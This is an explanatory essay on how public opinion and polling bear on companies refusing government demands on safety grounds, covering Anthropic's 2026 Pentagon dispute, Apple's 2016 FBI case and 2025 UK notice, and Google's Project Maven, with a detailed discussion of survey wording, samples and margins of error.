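# Public trust in AI companies and whether they can refuse the state on safety grounds

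## How public opinion can help a company that refuses the state

Governments buy much of their technology from private companies, which sometimes refuse to supply what a government wants. Public opinion matters in these disputes because a government has far more power than any one company, and a company that refuses it usually needs outside support. Three American cases have shaped the debate over whether companies should be able to refuse. In 2016 Apple would not write software to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. In 2018 Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, after its staff protested. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

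Refusal here means a company's decision not to supply, build or permit something a government wants, for stated reasons of safety or rights rather than price. Apple declined to build software that did not yet exist. Google chose to leave a contract it was already working on. Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the military under a contract that ruled out two uses.

Keeping a limit inside a contract is the most awkward of these positions, because the company still needs the customer's signature. Anthropic wrote in its public statement that its contracts had never included either of the disputed uses and should not start to. These were red lines, meaning uses that a company rules out in advance for every customer. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" term, which would let the government use the product for anything the law allows, without further limits from the supplier. *Corporations Constitute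 Intelligence* (2026), a critical paper on Anthropic's published rules for Claude, points out that the company told TIME its military models would not necessarily be trained on those rules. Limits on those models therefore depended largely on the contract.

### Holding and preventing

A refusal holds if the company keeps its limit and can withstand the consequences. It prevents the refused use if the government doesn't get it from another supplier either. People who argue about these cases often confuse the two, but a refusal can easily hold without preventing the use.

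Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic, according to the department's chief technology officer. Anthropic still had its limits, but they no longer covered most of that work. This is substitution, in which a government replaces a company that refuses with one that does not. The figure does not prove that the Pentagon now uses another company's model for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but Anthropic's terms would no longer prevent it.

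A company's refusal prevents the state from using a technology only if no one else can build it, every other capable supplier also refuses, or the law forbids the use. No single company fully controls any of these conditions. So a refusal can withstand government pressure, with or without public support, and still change little about what the government does.

### Four routes from opinion to protection

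Public support does nothing for a company until somebody acts on it, and there are four groups of people who might.

If people who approve of a company's refusal buy its products, their spending can offset the money the government takes away. *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, March 2026) reported that Claude had passed its rival ChatGPT in phone app downloads for the first time. Downloads don't necessarily bring in revenue, because many people who try an app never pay for it. But a company doesn't need majority support to benefit, since a few million new customers can matter a great deal to it even if most of the country has no view on the refusal.

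Skilled engineers are hard to replace, so managers who expect resignations over a contract have a reason to refuse it, or to stick to a refusal already made. Wider public opinion adds to this pressure only indirectly, by affecting how proud or embarrassed people are to say where they work and how easily the company hires.

Legislators can hold hearings, stop an agency from punishing a supplier, or write the company's limit into law. A statute binds every supplier, so this is the only one of the four routes that could reliably stop the state from getting what the company refuses to provide from another supplier. Legislation is slow, however, and members of Congress rarely work on issues that voters do not raise with them.

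Finally, officials may hold back from punishing a company if they expect it to hurt them politically. Anthropic's punishment was a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which can bar the supplier from defence work. A minister or cabinet secretary who fears bad headlines or a party revolt may not go that far. The opinion of the official's own supporters matters much more here than the national average.

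Courts are a separate protection because judges are supposed to apply the law whether or not a company is popular. Anthropic's litigation has gone both ways, and polls played no formal part in either ruling. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) reported in August that a federal judge had found that the government retaliated against the company. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) described the company's October request for the appeals court to reconsider a 2–1 ruling on its designation.

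### Trust, agreement and authority

Polls about these disputes can measure whether people trust the company, whether they agree with the limit it has set, or whether they think a company should be the one to set it. News reports often conflate the three.

ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll on trust in AI companies, limits on the use of AI, and companies' authority to set those limits. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026 for ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington. Only 14% named AI companies as the institution they trusted most with decisions about AI, the same share as the military and fewer than the 22% who chose an independent scientific or ethics board. Respondents could choose only one institution, so some who picked the board may also trust AI companies well enough. On the limits, 79% wanted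 a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous. A majority, 53%, said companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, while 29% would require them to give the military full access.

People can support an AI company's right to refuse the government without trusting the company, which may help explain why many more people back that right than name the companies as the ones they trust most. Carol, an invented voter, runs a bakery in Ohio. She thinks AI firms built their products on other people's work without asking, and she does not believe their privacy policies, so she would tell a pollster that she doesn't trust Anthropic. But she does not want the government to read everyone's messages without a warrant, so she agrees with Anthropic's limit, and she thinks a refusal from a company she dislikes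 is better than none. Her neighbour agrees with her on everything except that last point. He wants Congress to set the limit, because a firm with the power to refuse bad requests could later use it to refuse good ones.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* takes a view similar to the neighbour's. It credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company had, but concludes that the job belongs to public institutions. The difference between Carol and the neighbour has practical consequences for the company. Carol will not buy a subscription, so her support does not help Anthropic through sales, but she might well hold its punishment against her senator. The neighbour might press the same senator for a law without feeling any urge to defend the company.

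### Why the same public gives different answers

Salience is how much an issue matters to people and how much they have heard about it. In the ITIF poll, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and 12% had heard "a lot", so many respondents formed their opinions on the spot. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) cautions that events move opinion most when people are first learning about a topic, and that these shifts are sometimes short-lived. Low salience hurts the legislative route most, because politicians have little reason to act for voters who agree with a company but never think about the issue.

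A wording effect is a change in survey results caused by how a question is phrased. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, but support fell to 43% when the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties". Wording can affect answers about corporate refusals in the same way, since mentioning privacy raises different worries from mentioning national security. Respondents, particularly less informed ones, also tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads to them, so Pew prefers to offer a choice between two statements.

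The ITIF results may show a mild wording effect. In the poll, 67% said companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government wants to use the product differently, but support fell to 53% when the pollster asked people to weigh a company's right to restrict its technology against full military access. The two questions differ in both substance and wording, so the 14-point gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of either. To isolate a wording effect, pollsters split a sample at random and give each half a different version of the question.

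Partisan cues, such as a politician's name in a poll question, tell people which side their party is on and can change their answers more than any adjective. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a March survey of 1,541 registered voters, included a question that described the dispute as Anthropic against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. EMI Research Solutions (2026), a market-research firm, asked whether people supported AI companies' limits on government or military use and named no politician. Support was about equal among Republicans, Democrats and independents. The polls used different samples and questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of naming Hegseth. Answers to ITIF's question, which also named no politician, differed by 15 points between the parties,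 but that is much smaller than the 64-point gap in support for Anthropic in the Change Research survey. If naming a politician has that much effect, a refusal may be broadly popular until the president's party takes a position on it, which is about when the company needs the support.

### Who answers, and who pays

Many polls on these disputes use opt-in panels, which are made up of people who signed up to take online surveys, often for small rewards. For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. Pew has found that errors in opt-in surveys can be twice as large on average as those in probability samples.

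Some people do not answer online polls honestly. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 opt-in respondents four trap questions. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one question. Such respondents tend to say yes to everything, which would inflate support for any position that a "yes" answer endorses. A newer worry is that AI agents may be answering surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested for AI agents on seven platforms. The share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% to 41%, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person.

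The choice of survey panel alone can change the result. EMI Research Solutions, which combines several panels, found 47% support overall for AI companies' limits, but support was 52% in one panel and 36% in another. That 16-point gap is larger than many of the differences between groups that commentators write about.

AAPOR, the American Association for Public Opinion Research, advises journalists to find out who paid for a poll and whether they have a "dog in the fight". According to an essay from Brookings, the Washington research institute, interest groups pay for polls because the results persuade people by looking like neutral evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, released a poll during the Anthropic dispute together with its president's view that the results should guide how policymakers write the rules for military AI. A sponsor's interest affects which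 questions a pollster asks, even when the numbers are accurate, so the exact wording deserves more attention than the press release.

### The margin of error

The "plus or minus 3 points" that comes with a poll has a simple formula:

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number interviewed. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that if a pollster drew many random samples, about 95 in 100 would land within the margin of the true figure. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, so pollsters usually report that case. For 1,000 respondents, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or 0.031, about ±3 points. A subgroup a quarter of that size, such as 250 Republicans in the same poll, has twice the margin, 1.96 × √(0.25/250), or 0.062, about ±6 points.

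The margin of error on a lead is larger still, and Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* puts it at roughly double the margin on a single share. In the ITIF poll, Republicans who knew of the dispute favoured penalising Anthropic by 44% to 39%. If that group had about 250 people, the margin on the lead would be around 12 points, so the true lead could easily be a deficit.

The margin of error covers only chance variation from random sampling. Pew lists three other sources of error that the formula leaves out: people the pollster had no chance of reaching, people who declined to take part, and people who misunderstood the question or misreported their views. Morris compared 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the results and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, compared with an expected 5%. The real uncertainty was about double what the polls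 stated.

Many polling firms report a margin of error for opt-in samples, although the formula has no proper basis there because nobody knows the chance that a given person would end up in the panel. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) restricts the margin to probability-based surveys, and *Opt-in Online Research*, by the pollster Langer (2026), quotes the association's stronger verdict that reporting one for an opt-in sample is "misleading".

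According to Pew, an error of 4 or 5 points in an issue poll does little harm if the aim is to learn broadly where the public stands. The 79% who want a human to decide on lethal force would be a large majority under any plausible error. The 53% who would let companies restrict their technology might not be a majority, but polling error is much less likely to account for their 24-point lead over those who would require full access.

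## Apple and the FBI, 2016

In December 2015 Syed Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and later died in a shootout with police. The FBI recovered an iPhone that Farook had used and got a warrant to search it, but could not get past the passcode. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, the phone's security features would erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Apple gave investigators the data it held and had its engineers advise them. The dispute began when the FBI asked Apple to write new software.

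### What the FBI asked for

On 16 February 2016 prosecutors asked Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, for an order under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their other decisions effective. According to the National Law Review, they argued that only Apple could help, that the work would not burden the company unreasonably, and that the FBI could not get past the phone's security without Apple's help. Pym granted the order the same day.

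The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to disable the auto-erase function, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically instead of by hand, and remove any delay its software added between guesses. These changes would allow a "brute force" attack, in which a computer tries every possible passcode. An iPhone needs about 80 milliseconds to check each one, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes.

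The FBI could not write this software itself, because an iPhone loads system software only if it carries Apple's cryptographic signature. The order suggested a signed file that would run in the phone's temporary memory without changing the stored data. Apple would build the phone's unique identifier into the file so that it worked only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises while the FBI sent passcode guesses remotely. The company had five business days to object that the order was unreasonably burdensome.

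Apple objected publicly within hours. *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) said that the company complied with valid warrants and had no sympathy for terrorists, but that the FBI now wanted something "too dangerous to create". It compared the software to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks and said nobody could guarantee that the government would use it only once. Apple also objected to the legal method, arguing that if a court could use the 1789 law to make it weaken one phone, the government could later demand software that intercepted messages or switched on a microphone. Apple thought the FBI should have gone to Congress.

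Apple's comparison of the software to a master key was the weaker part of its argument. Altering the software to run on a second phone would have broken Apple's signature, so a stolen copy would have been much less useful to a thief than a master key. But Apple would still have known how to make another version, and courts could have ordered it to. The Justice Department was already asking for help with other phones. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist* begins with an application from October 2015, two months before the San Bernardino attack. That case concerned an iPhone from a New York drug investigation, and the judge refused the request, according to JURIST's *DOJ drops case against Apple after unlocking iPhone* (2016). The ruling, dated 29 February 2016, did not bind the court in California.

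Pym was due to hear both sides on 22 March. The day before, the government asked for a delay because an "outside party" might be able to open the phone. In the Department of Justice's *Government's Status Report* (2016), filed on 28 March, prosecutors wrote that they had the data and no longer needed Apple. Pym cancelled her order the next day. That left the law unsettled, since one magistrate judge had granted such an order, another had refused one, and no higher court had ruled on either.

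### What the pollsters asked

Two polls from the same week in February had opposite results. In one, recorded in Pew Research Center's *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline* (2016), interviewers first asked how much people had heard about a court ordering Apple to help unlock a phone used in "the San Bernardino terrorist attacks". They then read out, in random order, the FBI's statement that getting into the phone was "an important part" of its investigation and Apple's statement that unlocking it "could compromise the security of other users' information". Of those polled, 51% said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not.

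Ipsos' *Apple and the FBI Topline* (2016), a poll for Reuters, has a question with a different introduction. Ipsos described a phone used by "one of the shooters" and said Apple feared having to help "in future cases that may not be linked to national security", which would make hacking and data breaches possible. It then asked, "Do you agree or disagree with Apple's decision to oppose the court order?" This time 46% agreed with Apple and 35% disagreed.

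iMediaEthics' *Dueling Polls by Pew and Reuters/Ipsos* faulted both pollsters. It argued that Pew had framed the matter as terrorism before asking for an opinion and had barely explained Apple's worry, while Ipsos had explained Apple's argument at length and left out the FBI's.

A third poll suggests that hearing one side is not enough to win people over. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2016) shows that Rasmussen also gave only the company's side: "Apple says the privacy of all its customers is potentially at stake." Yet 50% of likely voters disagreed with Apple's refusal and 36% agreed, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Is Apple Right To Challenge The FBI?*. However, Rasmussen called Farook "one of the terrorists who committed the massacre" and gave Apple's worry one short sentence, with no mention of hackers. The samples also differed, because Rasmussen telephoned likely voters while Ipsos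 drew adults from online panels.

The order of the questions may also have helped Apple in the Ipsos poll. Ipsos's results list several privacy questions before the one about Apple. One asked whether people would give up the privacy of their email to help foil foreign terrorist plots, and 69% said no. If respondents answered in the listed order, many had just refused to give up their email privacy when they were asked about Apple's refusal.

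In March, an NBC News and Wall Street Journal poll gave people a full argument for each side. According to NBC News' *Americans Divided on Whether Apple Should Help FBI*, one argument was that Apple should cooperate "because this is an issue of national security" and the government should have all available information. The other was that Apple should not cooperate, because the Justice Department would want to use the software in other kinds of cases and it "might make it easier for hackers or foreign governments to steal data". Apple's side led by five points, which is about the margin of error on that lead, so the two sides may have been level. *A New Poll Shows the Apple-Government Fight Has Split America* (Chew, 2016) reported the result as an even split.

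Two other polls favoured the FBI. A Morning Consult survey, covered by The Verge and Fox News' *Americans are siding with the FBI in iPhone battle with Apple* (2016), found that a majority supported unlocking the phone. Half of respondents to a CBS News/New York Times poll also supported it, according to CBS News' *Apple isn't backing down on iPhone privacy battle*.

| Poll | Dates in 2016 | Who answered | For helping the FBI | For Apple's refusal |
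|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports | 17–18 February | 1,000 likely voters | 50% | 36% |
| Pew Research Center | 18–21 February | 1,002 adults | 51% | 38% |
| Ipsos, for Reuters | 19–23 February | 1,284 adults, online | 35% | 46% |
| Morning Consult, in The Verge | 24–25 February | 1,935 registered voters | 51% | 33% |
| NBC News/Wall Street Journal | 3–6 March | 1,200 registered voters | 42% | 47% |
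| CBS News/New York Times | published by 19 March | more than 1,000 people | 50% | 45% |

Apple had the most support when poll questions emphasized future cases and other people's data, and less when they asked about opening one phone, particularly a terrorist's. Gruber (2016), a blogger who writes mainly about Apple, objected to the word "unlock" because the court had ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode. "Unlock" suggests that Apple already had a key and was refusing to use it. None of these pollsters split a sample to test the wording, so it is unknown how much of the gap came from any particular phrase.

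Better information might not have won Apple a majority. In the CBS News/New York Times poll, Gruber noted, more than eight in ten people thought helping the FBI was at least somewhat likely to set a precedent, and two-thirds thought it would probably make other iPhones more vulnerable to hackers. Only 45% wanted Apple to refuse, so at least a third of the sample expected a precedent and still did not back the company. Many of them presumably thought the contents of Farook's phone were worth the risk. In Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple in Dispute Over Unlocking*, people who had heard a lot about the case held much the same views as people who had heard less.

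Party mattered less than it did in the polls that named Hegseth ten years later. Pew found that 56% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats wanted the phone unlocked. The Ipsos poll showed a wider gap, with 54% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans backing Apple, according to the Daily Dot. Neither party's supporters had a clear cue to follow, since a Democratic administration was taking Apple to court and Donald Trump, then running for the Republican nomination, was calling for a boycott of it.

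### What trust bought Apple

In 2015, Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans said technology companies had a positive effect on the way things were going in the country, while 17% said the effect was negative. Months later, however, just over a third of people in Pew's poll on the iPhone dispute sided with Apple. The share with a positive view of technology companies fell sharply in the years after the dispute.

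Apple had public goodwill but could not count on public agreement, the reverse of the AI companies' position in the 2026 ITIF poll. People who thought smartphones and search engines had made the country better could still expect a company to help the FBI after a massacre.

Apple's own customers were divided. Pew found that 47% of iPhone owners favoured unlocking the phone and 43% opposed it. The sample included only about 350 iPhone owners, so that lead means little, but the result does rule out overwhelming support for the refusal among Apple's customers. Owners of other smartphones favoured unlocking by 53% to 38%. These figures would have given a company little reason to expect that such a refusal would attract new customers.

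Trust may still have helped Apple lose by a smaller margin. Fortune (2016) compared the Pew result, 51% support for the FBI, with a December 2015 survey in which 56% of Americans worried that the government was doing too little to protect the country and 28% that it had gone too far in restricting civil liberties. The FBI's support looked weak by comparison. It is hard to know whether this was because of goodwill towards Apple or because people found its argument about hackers convincing.

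Opinion on surveillance also shifted. *More Americans support Apple than FBI in iPhone battle, poll shows* (Geller) reports that between December and March, the share of people who worried more that the government would not go far enough to track terrorists fell eight points to 47%, while the share who worried more that it would go too far rose four points to 44%. Apple's campaign may have contributed, but the December poll was taken in the same month as the San Bernardino attack, and fear of terrorism would probably have eased by March anyway.

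A divided public still helped Apple in Congress, because an even split gives politicians little reason to act. Lawmakers were considering a bill that might have required companies to build in access for investigators, and another to create a commission on digital security. Neither became law. Apple had said that the FBI should take its request to Congress, but Apple did not need Congress to pass anything. It would have needed much stronger public support if it had required a new law to protect it.

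### Why the refusal held

According to the official explanation, public opinion played no part in the decision to end the case. Eileen Decker, the US attorney, said the decision was "based solely on the fact that" a third party had helped the government into the phone, the German broadcaster DW reported. Prosecutors had a reason to say this even if they feared losing, because admitting that fear would have encouraged other companies to resist. They had lost in New York three weeks before they asked for the delay. But the timing fits Decker's account, and even a government that expected to win would have had little reason to continue once it had the data.

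The outside party undercut the government's claim that only Apple could help. The FBI got into Farook's phone, so Apple did not prevent the search, but it did prevent the creation of its own signed tool for weakening an iPhone. It also avoided a ruling that could have forced it to make more of them. Apple said in a statement carried by Courthouse News that neither the backdoor nor the dangerous precedent had come about, and that the government should never have brought the case. The New York dispute ended similarly in April, when the Justice Department dropped its request after somebody gave it the passcode.

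Apple had the money to appeal the order for years, with revenue of about $234 billion in the 2015 financial year. Theodore Boutrous, one of the best-known appeals lawyers in the country, led its legal team. A small company facing the same order might have run out of money before an outside party offered the FBI another way into the phone.

The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's file lists a joint brief supporting Apple from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and others, and a separate group of supporters that included Twitter, eBay and Reddit. Some of these companies competed with Apple, but a court that could order Apple to rewrite its software could have ordered them to do the same. Their support made Apple's position look like the industry's view rather than one firm's marketing. It did not limit the FBI's alternatives, because no rival could sign software for an iPhone.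 Sheriffs, police chiefs, prosecutors and relatives of some of the victims also sought to be heard in the case, so not all the sympathetic groups were on Apple's side.

Apple's other advantage was that the FBI was not its customer. Apple earned most of its money from people buying phones, and the government had no contract to cancel. The FBI had to go to court, where Apple could see the demand, answer it in public and appeal. Google and Anthropic were supplying the military when their disputes began, so the military could stop buying from them without a judge's approval.

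That advantage would not have lasted if Apple had lost in court. A final ruling against it would have left it to write the software or face penalties for contempt. Apple never had to choose, because the FBI found another way into the phone. That probably protected Apple most, since it ended the case before anyone could test the company's other protections. Apple's money and lawyers come next, because they kept the case open for the six weeks this took. The polls give little reason to think the public would have rescued Apple.

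### Britain's secret order

Apple faced a similar demand in Britain in 2025, with much less opportunity to argue its case in public. In January of that year the Home Office, the interior ministry, served it with a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain a way for the authorities to access data. The order targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups so that only the customer holds the keys. British law forbids a company to reveal such a notice, so Apple could not publish a letter to its customers as it had in 2016, and pollsters could not ask about the order until journalists uncovered it in February.

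Apple responded on 21 February 2025 by ending Advanced Data Protection for new users in Britain, and said that existing users would eventually have to turn it off. It repeated that it had never built a backdoor and never would. It also challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about state surveillance, and in April the judges rejected the government's attempt to keep even the basic details of the case secret.

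The most effective pressure on the British government seems to have come from Washington. The original order could have reached the data of people outside Britain, and American politicians from both parties objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order. In October, however, news reports revealed that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, covering only British users. That removed the Americans' main reason to object. Advanced Data Protection was still unavailable to new users in Britain.

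Apple kept its promise not to build a backdoor, but its British customers lost the protection the promise was meant to preserve. Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud backups and can hand over their contents under a valid warrant. The British government gained much of the access it wanted to the data of anyone in Britain who could no longer turn on the stronger encryption setting, without Apple having to write new software.

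## Google and Project Maven, 2018

Google's leaders were keen to work for the Pentagon in 2018, but their staff made them stop work on Project Maven, the military's drone-footage programme. Two years earlier, Apple's leaders had themselves chosen to fight the FBI. According to *Project Maven* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the programme began under Robert Work, a deputy defence secretary who worried about China's progress in military AI.

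Maven's software used machine learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, to identify vehicles and other objects in the footage, classify them and track their movements. Human analysts then reviewed what it flagged. Google and the Pentagon said that Google's products would not create a weapon that could fire without a human operator. But better video analysis could help the military choose people to strike, as The Irish Times noted in *Google employees make stand against US drone programme*. It could also help the military avoid killing civilians by mistake.

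Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal. Google's sales team secured terms that barred press releases without both sides' consent, according to The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later told staff that the deal was worth "only" $9 million. According to the leaked emails, Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, out of a total of $25 million to $30 million.

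One email also mentioned $250 million a year once the programme had grown. The Intercept took this as Google's expected revenue, but the wording, "expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year", could equally describe the Pentagon's whole budget for Maven. The sales team also had a larger contract in mind. The Pentagon was preparing a cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), and Google's executives saw Maven as closely related to it.

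### The staff revolt

Most Google employees knew nothing about Maven until word spread inside the company in late February 2018. The press broke the story in March, and staff began signing a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Global News printed the full text in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. The letter begins, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signers wanted Google to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

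Much of the employees' argument was about reputation. They wrote that Google was "already struggling to keep the public's trust" and that the contract would do lasting damage to its brand and its ability to hire, but they gave no figures. Google's executives had worried about the same thing months earlier, also without any measure of how the public would react. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist of the cloud business, had warned colleagues that news of the contract would be "red meat to the media".

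The letter had more than 3,100 signatures in early April, when Google employed more than 70,000 people. Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 signatures by mid-May, and Firstpost reported more than 4,600 in early June, between 6% and 7% of the workforce. Dozens of the signers were senior engineers.

About a dozen Google employees resigned over Project Maven. Some thought humans rather than algorithms should do potentially lethal work, and others objected to Google doing any military work at all. Several told Gizmodo that executives had stopped listening, and one had decided they could no longer recommend the company as a place to work. The number was small for a company of Google's size, but these were the first known mass resignations there over a business decision.

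Google called its work "non-offensive" but would not show reporters the relevant contract language. It said the Pentagon was using open-source software, available to any Google Cloud customer, on unclassified data. This defence was awkward because it also meant the military could keep using the software if Google left.

Most of the outside support came from people in similar jobs. The Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, petitioned Google to drop Maven and asked Amazon and IBM to refuse Pentagon work. Academics also wrote an open letter, and Casilli (2018), in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*, described being among the first to sign it.

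On 1 June Greene told her staff that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google would finish the contract, which ran until March 2019, and not renew it, although the letter had demanded immediate cancellation. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that the company hoped to head off a rebellion.

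Google lost little money by giving way to its staff. Even the higher figure of $15 million was trivial for a company with revenue of more than $110 billion in 2017. AI researchers were scarce and rivals were competing to hire them, so a reputation that put off recruits would have hurt Google more than losing the contract. The decision would have been harder if the staff had objected to something that earned much more money.

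The staff also had good tools for organising, since Google had long encouraged them to argue with management on internal message boards. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said in an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that the company afterwards shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. She thought this and layoffs across the industry had made protest harder to organise.

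### What the AI Principles ruled out

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. Google's *AI Principles* sets out objectives, beginning with "Be socially beneficial", and promises to name areas of work that the company will not pursue. News reports by AFP, in *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018), City AM, in *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles*, and Trusted Reviews described four exclusions:

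- technologies that cause overall harm or are likely to;
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies that contravene international law and human rights.

These were red lines because they applied to every customer, but they were much narrower than the policy the staff had asked for. The list did not rule out all warfare technology, and Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

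It is unclear whether the principles would have excluded Maven. Google said the software flagged images for people to review and was meant to save lives, so a lawyer could argue that injury was not its principal purpose. Staff could have replied that flagging a vehicle directly facilitates injury if the Air Force then bombs it. The surveillance rule would not have settled the question either, because governments disagree about what the accepted norms are. Google decided how to apply the principles through internal reviews and could change them without anyone else's approval. It removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

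The principles did play a part in a much larger decision, Google's withdrawal from the competition for JEDI in October 2018. Google said it "couldn't be assured" that the contract would fit them, according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*. Google also said it lacked some of the security clearances the work required. Because it might not have won anyway, its withdrawal is weak evidence that it would give up a lot for its principles.

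Microsoft employees also asked their company to withdraw from JEDI. Microsoft kept its bid and won the contract in October 2019. Its president, Brad Smith, argued that the people who defend the country needed the company's support, and that taking part would give Microsoft a say in how the military used new technology. An employee protest could therefore fail when management wanted the contract and was prepared to defend it in public.

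### What the public thought of military AI

Pollsters rarely asked whether Google was right to leave Maven. The closest evidence comes from two surveys that summer about AI in general.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov between 6 and 14 June 2018, starting five days after Greene's announcement. They asked how much confidence people had in various bodies to develop AI in the public's best interests. Half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, 49% in the US military and 44% in technology companies. Each person rated five of 15 bodies, chosen at random, so each body received about 670 ratings. With samples of that size, the five-point gap between the military and the companies could be due to chance.

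Google's customer was therefore at least as trusted as the technology industry in the week Google published its principles. Google's rating may have been lower than 44%, because people were less confident in each big company they were asked about than in "tech companies" as a group. Facebook came last, and more than four in ten people had no confidence in it at all.

Technology companies did better on a separate question about managing how AI is developed and used, with 41% expressing confidence in them, against 26% for the federal government. Zhang and Dafoe also found that people considered AI-assisted surveillance one of the most important problems to manage. A company that refused the military over surveillance might have had public sympathy in 2018, although the survey had no question about such a case.

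An August 2018 Brookings survey came closer to the subject of Maven. Brookings asked 2,000 adult internet users online, "Should AI technologies be developed for warfare?" and then asked again with the condition "if we know adversaries already are developing them".

| Answer | Develop AI for warfare | If adversaries are already developing it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 45% |
| No | 39% | 25% |
| Don't know | 32% | 30% |

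Support was nine points below opposition when adversaries were not mentioned and 20 points above it when they were. Most of the change came from people who had been opposed, since the share with no opinion barely changed. When adversaries were mentioned, support was 51% among men and 39% among women, and 51% in the Northeast compared with 41% in the West, where many of the big technology companies are based.

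The survey's phrase "AI for warfare" could mean anything from a supply database to an armed robot, and people who had just answered the first question could see the purpose of the second. Google also donated the survey platform, less than three months after it decided to leave Maven. Brookings stated that the donation did not influence its questions or findings, and the results don't obviously make Google look good.

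In an experiment, Zhang and Dafoe told all participants that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China, then gave some of them a short article arguing that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. The article had no detectable effect on support for more military AI. An article about the danger of a catastrophic war reduced support slightly. Perhaps news of the race had already persuaded the people whom the nationalist argument could persuade, in which case learning that a rival exists may affect opinion more than a politician's speech about it.

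In a more recent Gallup poll, as in the Brookings one, support for AI-enabled weapons depended on whether other countries developed them first. This is a problem for any company that refuses military work, since its critics can always point to a foreign government that faces no such refusals.

Brookings also asked who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed. Half of respondents had no answer, 19% chose the general public, 11% company leaders and 9% legislators. Yet 67% thought companies should have a code of AI ethics, the kind of document Google had just published.

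### What AI professionals thought

Surveys of people who build AI found more varied opinions about working with the Pentagon than the letter suggested. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reported a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies between March and May 2020. Of the 140 who answered a question about how they felt about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

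Only 4% of those contacted took part in the survey, so it is hard to know whom the results represent. People who disliked the military may have deleted the email or been especially eager to reply. An invitation that did not mention national security got much the same response rate, which is mildly reassuring.

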